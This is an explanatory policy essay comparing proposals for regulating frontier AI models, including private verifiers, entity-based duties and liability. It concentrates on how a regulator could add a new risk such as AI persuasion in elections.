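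The Cato Institute wants Congress to create a process that has clear limits and applies only to significant risks. It considers the White House's informal reviews in 2026 worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a regulator like the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. So Cato and the supporters of an agency both want published criteria, but they disagree about whether officials should approve models in advance.

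### Competing private verifiers

Private verifiers can replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy, without a formal rulemaking. California adopted a mild version of this idea on 9 September 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. From 2029, only auditors on the state's register may carry out the audits covered by AB 1405.

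OpenAI supported both bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Six days later, it also backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Developers may hire whichever evaluator asks the least of them. Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on rigour and randomly assign highly rated ones in the most important cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

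ARI is more cautious because it sees no healthy market for verifiers yet. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, government examiners would conduct all the examinations at first. Later, each developer would also have to be examined by a verifier it chose. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still conduct a share of the examinations itself. A kind of risk would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that it had enough competent verifiers.

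Khan asks whether the government needs private verifiers at all. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could examine each one directly, which might be faster and more independent. ARI replies in effect that the work will grow as developers release more models and regulators add more risks. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they support ARI's approach of starting with the government and bringing in private firms if it can't keep up.

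Verifiers should not decide which risks go on the list. A firm that sells persuasion tests would profit if testing for persuasion became mandatory, and a firm without that expertise would have a reason to call the risk speculative.

### Duties on the whole company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large developers rather than individual models. They suggest spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development as one trigger. They compare AI developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

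Some risks also come from a combination of systems inside a company. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither would be very dangerous alone, so a regulator that examined models one at a time might approve both.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, including unreleased ones. This approach is attractive for new risks because a developer that noticed a jump in persuasive ability would have to report it even if no law mentioned persuasion. They also argue that the law should not use dangerous capabilities to decide which companies it covers, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

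A company could try to avoid the rules by spreading its spending across several subsidiaries, but courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well below the threshold, and they admit they have no very good answer to this objection. The problem could be severe for persuasion, because a political consultancy might run a very effective campaign with a fairly small model.

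Their proposal also leaves open what the duties should be, which could range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. It mainly specifies who has to answer the regulator's questions, so it could work with almost any method of choosing the risks.

### No approval, only liability

The remaining option is to let companies release what they like and hold them responsible for the harm they cause. Developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care, which can cover dangers nobody has listed, and fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI. Companies that harm nobody would avoid the cost of an approval process, and no official could delay a model for political reasons.

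Khan gives the main objection, that liability does not undo a biological attack or a loss of control. The company may also be unable to pay for the damage. In the case of persuasion, a voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot has no obvious injury to sue over, and it would be almost impossible to prove that such conversations decided an election. Liability would work better where a model talked people out of their savings.

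Most of the main proposals would keep liability alongside regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI all reject blanket legal immunity for companies that follow the rules.

### What would the proposals do about persuasion?

| Proposal | Does it name persuasion? | Who could add a risk? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Not specified | Only the developer, under the evaluation rules |
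| Anthropic's framework | No | Not specified, though it expects changes | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes, as harmful manipulation | The regulator | Senior officials for 72 hours, longer if they go to court |
| ControlAI's regulator | No | Probably the expert board | The board |

Under the OpenAI blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. Developers would publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and proposes a limited extension instead. Her suggestion seems better for new risks, because an agency that has just discovered one is likely to be short of staff and tests. OpenAI still has good reason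 to want a deadline, since without one an underfunded agency could hold up the whole industry.

Anthropic gives legislators options for blocking or discouraging dangerous releases. One is to let the agency act only on specific violations, for example when an independent evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe. Another is to require the agency to sue. Both would make political retaliation harder. But Anthropic asks evaluators to look at four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. An agency that could act only on those evaluators' findings could not address risks from persuasion.

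ARI has the clearest answer. Its list of risks already includes harmful manipulation, especially influence operations by foreign states. The regulator could add risks but never "summarily remove" one. ARI's reason is that each risk is in the statute. That reasoning doesn't obviously protect risks the regulator adds itself, so a law following this model would need a separate rule on removing them.

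Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would face a similar accusation. The companies' proposals would exempt small firms, but Khan points out that a start-up would still face the cost of audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier.

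The companies also have an interest in which risks the list leaves out. Khan notes that OpenAI's narrow definition of safety excludes privacy, discrimination and fraud, which could impose continuing costs on its products. It also excludes persuasion, which OpenAI had already dropped from its own framework in 2025. There are good reasons for a short list, but they are less convincing when they come from companies that would have to pay for the tests.

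### Persuasion under the EU rules and the FRONTIER Act

The EU does not need to add persuasion as a risk, because its Code of Practice already lists harmful manipulation. Signatories would have to consider the June study, and their six-monthly reports on their most capable models should have reflected it by about mid-December 2026. The AI Office could ask about it sooner.

The Code does not set a threshold for when a model's persuasive ability is too high. Each company sets its own, and OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. A company that hasn't signed the Code could go further and use the 2025 finding about model size to argue that the risk isn't systemic.

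The FRONTIER Act's list does not include persuasion, and the closest case it might cover is probably fraud. If an agent acting without meaningful human oversight persuaded people to hand over more than $1 billion in a single incident, a lawyer might call that theft. An election campaign would not qualify, however many people it misled.

Only Congress could add persuasion to the list, so no one would have had to act on the June experiments even if the bill had already been law.

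### The parts of a faster procedure

A legislature could write a general standard of harm and attach a schedule of named risks that an agency can amend. This would avoid the main weakness of a closed list while still limiting what the agency could regulate. Companies would face some uncertainty because they couldn't know what the schedule will contain next year. The wording of the standard matters most. If it counts only deaths and financial damage, the agency will probably never be able to add election manipulation, however good the evidence.

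The agency would need criteria for adding a risk. It might have to show that a model's ability could credibly lead to the harm, and that frontier models make the harm substantially easier to cause than existing tools do. The June study is strong on the second point and weaker on the first. Such criteria would answer part of Cato's objection, because a company could challenge an addition that failed them. They should not require a finished test, since new risks rarely have one.

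Removing a risk needs rules too, or a new administration could quietly drop a category its supporters disliked. The simplest rule would require the same evidence, public comments and written reasons for removing a risk as for adding one. But if removal is too hard, the list will only grow, and testers will spend their time on outdated risks. ARI would go further and forbid the regulator to accept lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. That would prevent backsliding, but it might also keep an overcautious margin in place for years.

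A busy agency can easily ignore an inconvenient study, so the law could list events that force it to open a review within a fixed time, such as a serious incident, a large preregistered experiment or a warning from an examiner. ARI would require examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the company's own framework addresses. Some mandatory reviews will turn out to be a waste of time. Developers might also avoid research that could trigger one, so some of the triggers should come from outside the companies. ARI's promise that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone should help a little.

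Temporary listing lets the agency act before it is certain. The listing ends on a fixed date unless the agency completes a full rulemaking, so a mistaken listing can't become permanent through neglect. Companies may still have to pay for tests that prove unnecessary, and legislators may keep extending a temporary listing, as they did with fentanyl. ARI would similarly have the entire regime expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force a review, but a divided Congress could let a successful regime lapse by accident.

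An independent scientific panel would make the agency less dependent on the companies for expertise. Khan warns that industry will shape any benchmark it helps to develop, even if a public body officially writes it. "Adaptive" rules have a similar problem, because a regulator that keeps revising them is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. She proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. However, a panel would add some weeks to each decision, and many of the best candidates will have worked for a frontier laboratory. The panel could estimate how much more persuasive a model is than a trained canvasser, but it could not determine how much persuasion a democracy should tolerate.

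Quick access to a court protects companies from politically motivated decisions, and Cato, Anthropic and ARI come closest to agreeing on this part of the design. A regime must also settle whether an order takes effect before the judge rules. Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order applies at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. A judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard suits a case where an AI agent is already breaking into computers. Persuasion would rarely meet it, because its effects build up over a campaign.

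Listing a risk without a test for it produces mostly paperwork. Funding test development would prevent that, but the proposals differ over who should pay. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI and let it give grants to outside testers, while ControlAI would rely on licence fees. Khan thinks salaries are a bigger problem than computing costs, because the government has to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. A body that gives grants will also influence which testing methods succeed, so it should publish its reasons for choosing the ones it funds.

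### An illustrative timetable

The following design is an illustration that no government or organisation has proposed. It assumes that the legislature's general standard lists covert or deceptive interference in national elections as a harm. Time is counted from 15 June 2026, when the scientific panel receives the persuasion study.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 June 2026 | The panel accepts the study as grounds for a review |
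| 30 | 15 July | The panel publishes its advice |
| 45 | 30 July | The agency lists persuasion for one year and gives its reasons |
| 75 | 29 August | Last day for developers to challenge the listing in court |
| 105 | 28 September | Developers file their first test results |
| 135 | 28 October | Deadline for the court's decision |
| 180 | 12 December | The agency proposes a permanent entry, including a threshold |
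| 240 | 10 February 2027 | Public comments close |
| 360 | 10 June 2027 | The agency makes its final decision |
| 410 | 30 July 2027 | The temporary listing expires |

In July 2026, the panel might reasonably have advised that the evidence was strong for text conversations but thin for real elections. The agency could then have required large developers to run a common persuasion test, report the results and watch for customers who conduct political conversations on a huge scale. The temporary listing would not let the agency block a release. A duty to test and report should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a limit on a model's output.

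The test could probably have been ready within the 60 days between listing and filing, because researchers could have adapted the online experiments. A new laboratory trial in biology could not have met that deadline. The first results would have arrived on 28 September, five weeks before the midterm elections. They might not have changed anyone's behaviour, but campaigns, journalists and voters would have known which models were the most persuasive. An unscrupulous campaign could also have used the ranking to choose a model, so the agency might have to keep some details confidential.

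By June 2027, the agency would have had nearly a year of evidence. If other trials had found that the effect disappeared after a few days, the agency could let the listing expire. If the effect lasted, it could make the entry permanent and set a level above which developers would need stronger safeguards. The agency could extend the temporary listing once, by 90 days, if the panel explained publicly why the evidence was not ready. Without that extension, a late decision would automatically end the companies' obligations, which is the flaw Khan found in OpenAI's deadline.

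White House reviews could take 180 of the 315 days between the temporary listing and the final decision, so Congress would probably have to exempt the agency from them. Congress would also have to let the agency list a risk temporarily without taking comments first. The design would still miss the consultancy with a small model unless the agency could extend the rules' coverage as well as the schedule of risks.

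The EU was quicker to cover persuasion because its Code had named manipulation almost a year before the June study appeared. The composite design would begin later but end with a common test and a public threshold. Naming a danger in advance is better when experts can foresee it, while the composite is more useful for dangers they have missed.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could repeat the June experiments with smaller models to see whether rules for large developers would cover most of the danger. They could also follow voters for several weeks to see whether their new opinions last. The dispute over private verifiers is partly factual too. Nobody knows whether enough competent firms will appear, but ARI's phases would show this before anyone depended on those firms.

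The risk of abuse is harder to measure. Cato treats the events of June 2026 as evidence that officials will use whatever power they have against companies they dislike. Supporters of licensing can reply that those events show what happens without published criteria and proper appeals. Both readings fit the public record, because the government never released its evidence about the models.

More research would not settle the disagreements about values. ControlAI would forbid any AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, while OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Even with better tests, they could still disagree about whether humanity should take the risk. The proposals also differ on whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. OpenAI's proposal would grant permission automatically after a missed deadline, which risks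 releasing more dangerous models, while ControlAI's licences risk holding back more safe ones.

People who agree on all the experimental results about persuasion may still disagree about the harm. One person may see a model that wins arguments with accurate information as an improvement on most political advertising. Another may object that whoever can afford the most conversations will have an unfair influence on an election's result, even if every message is true. A panel of scientists has no special authority to choose between these views. Legislators would have to make that choice when they wrote the general standard, and they should probably do so before a particular model or election gives either party a reason to prefer one answer.
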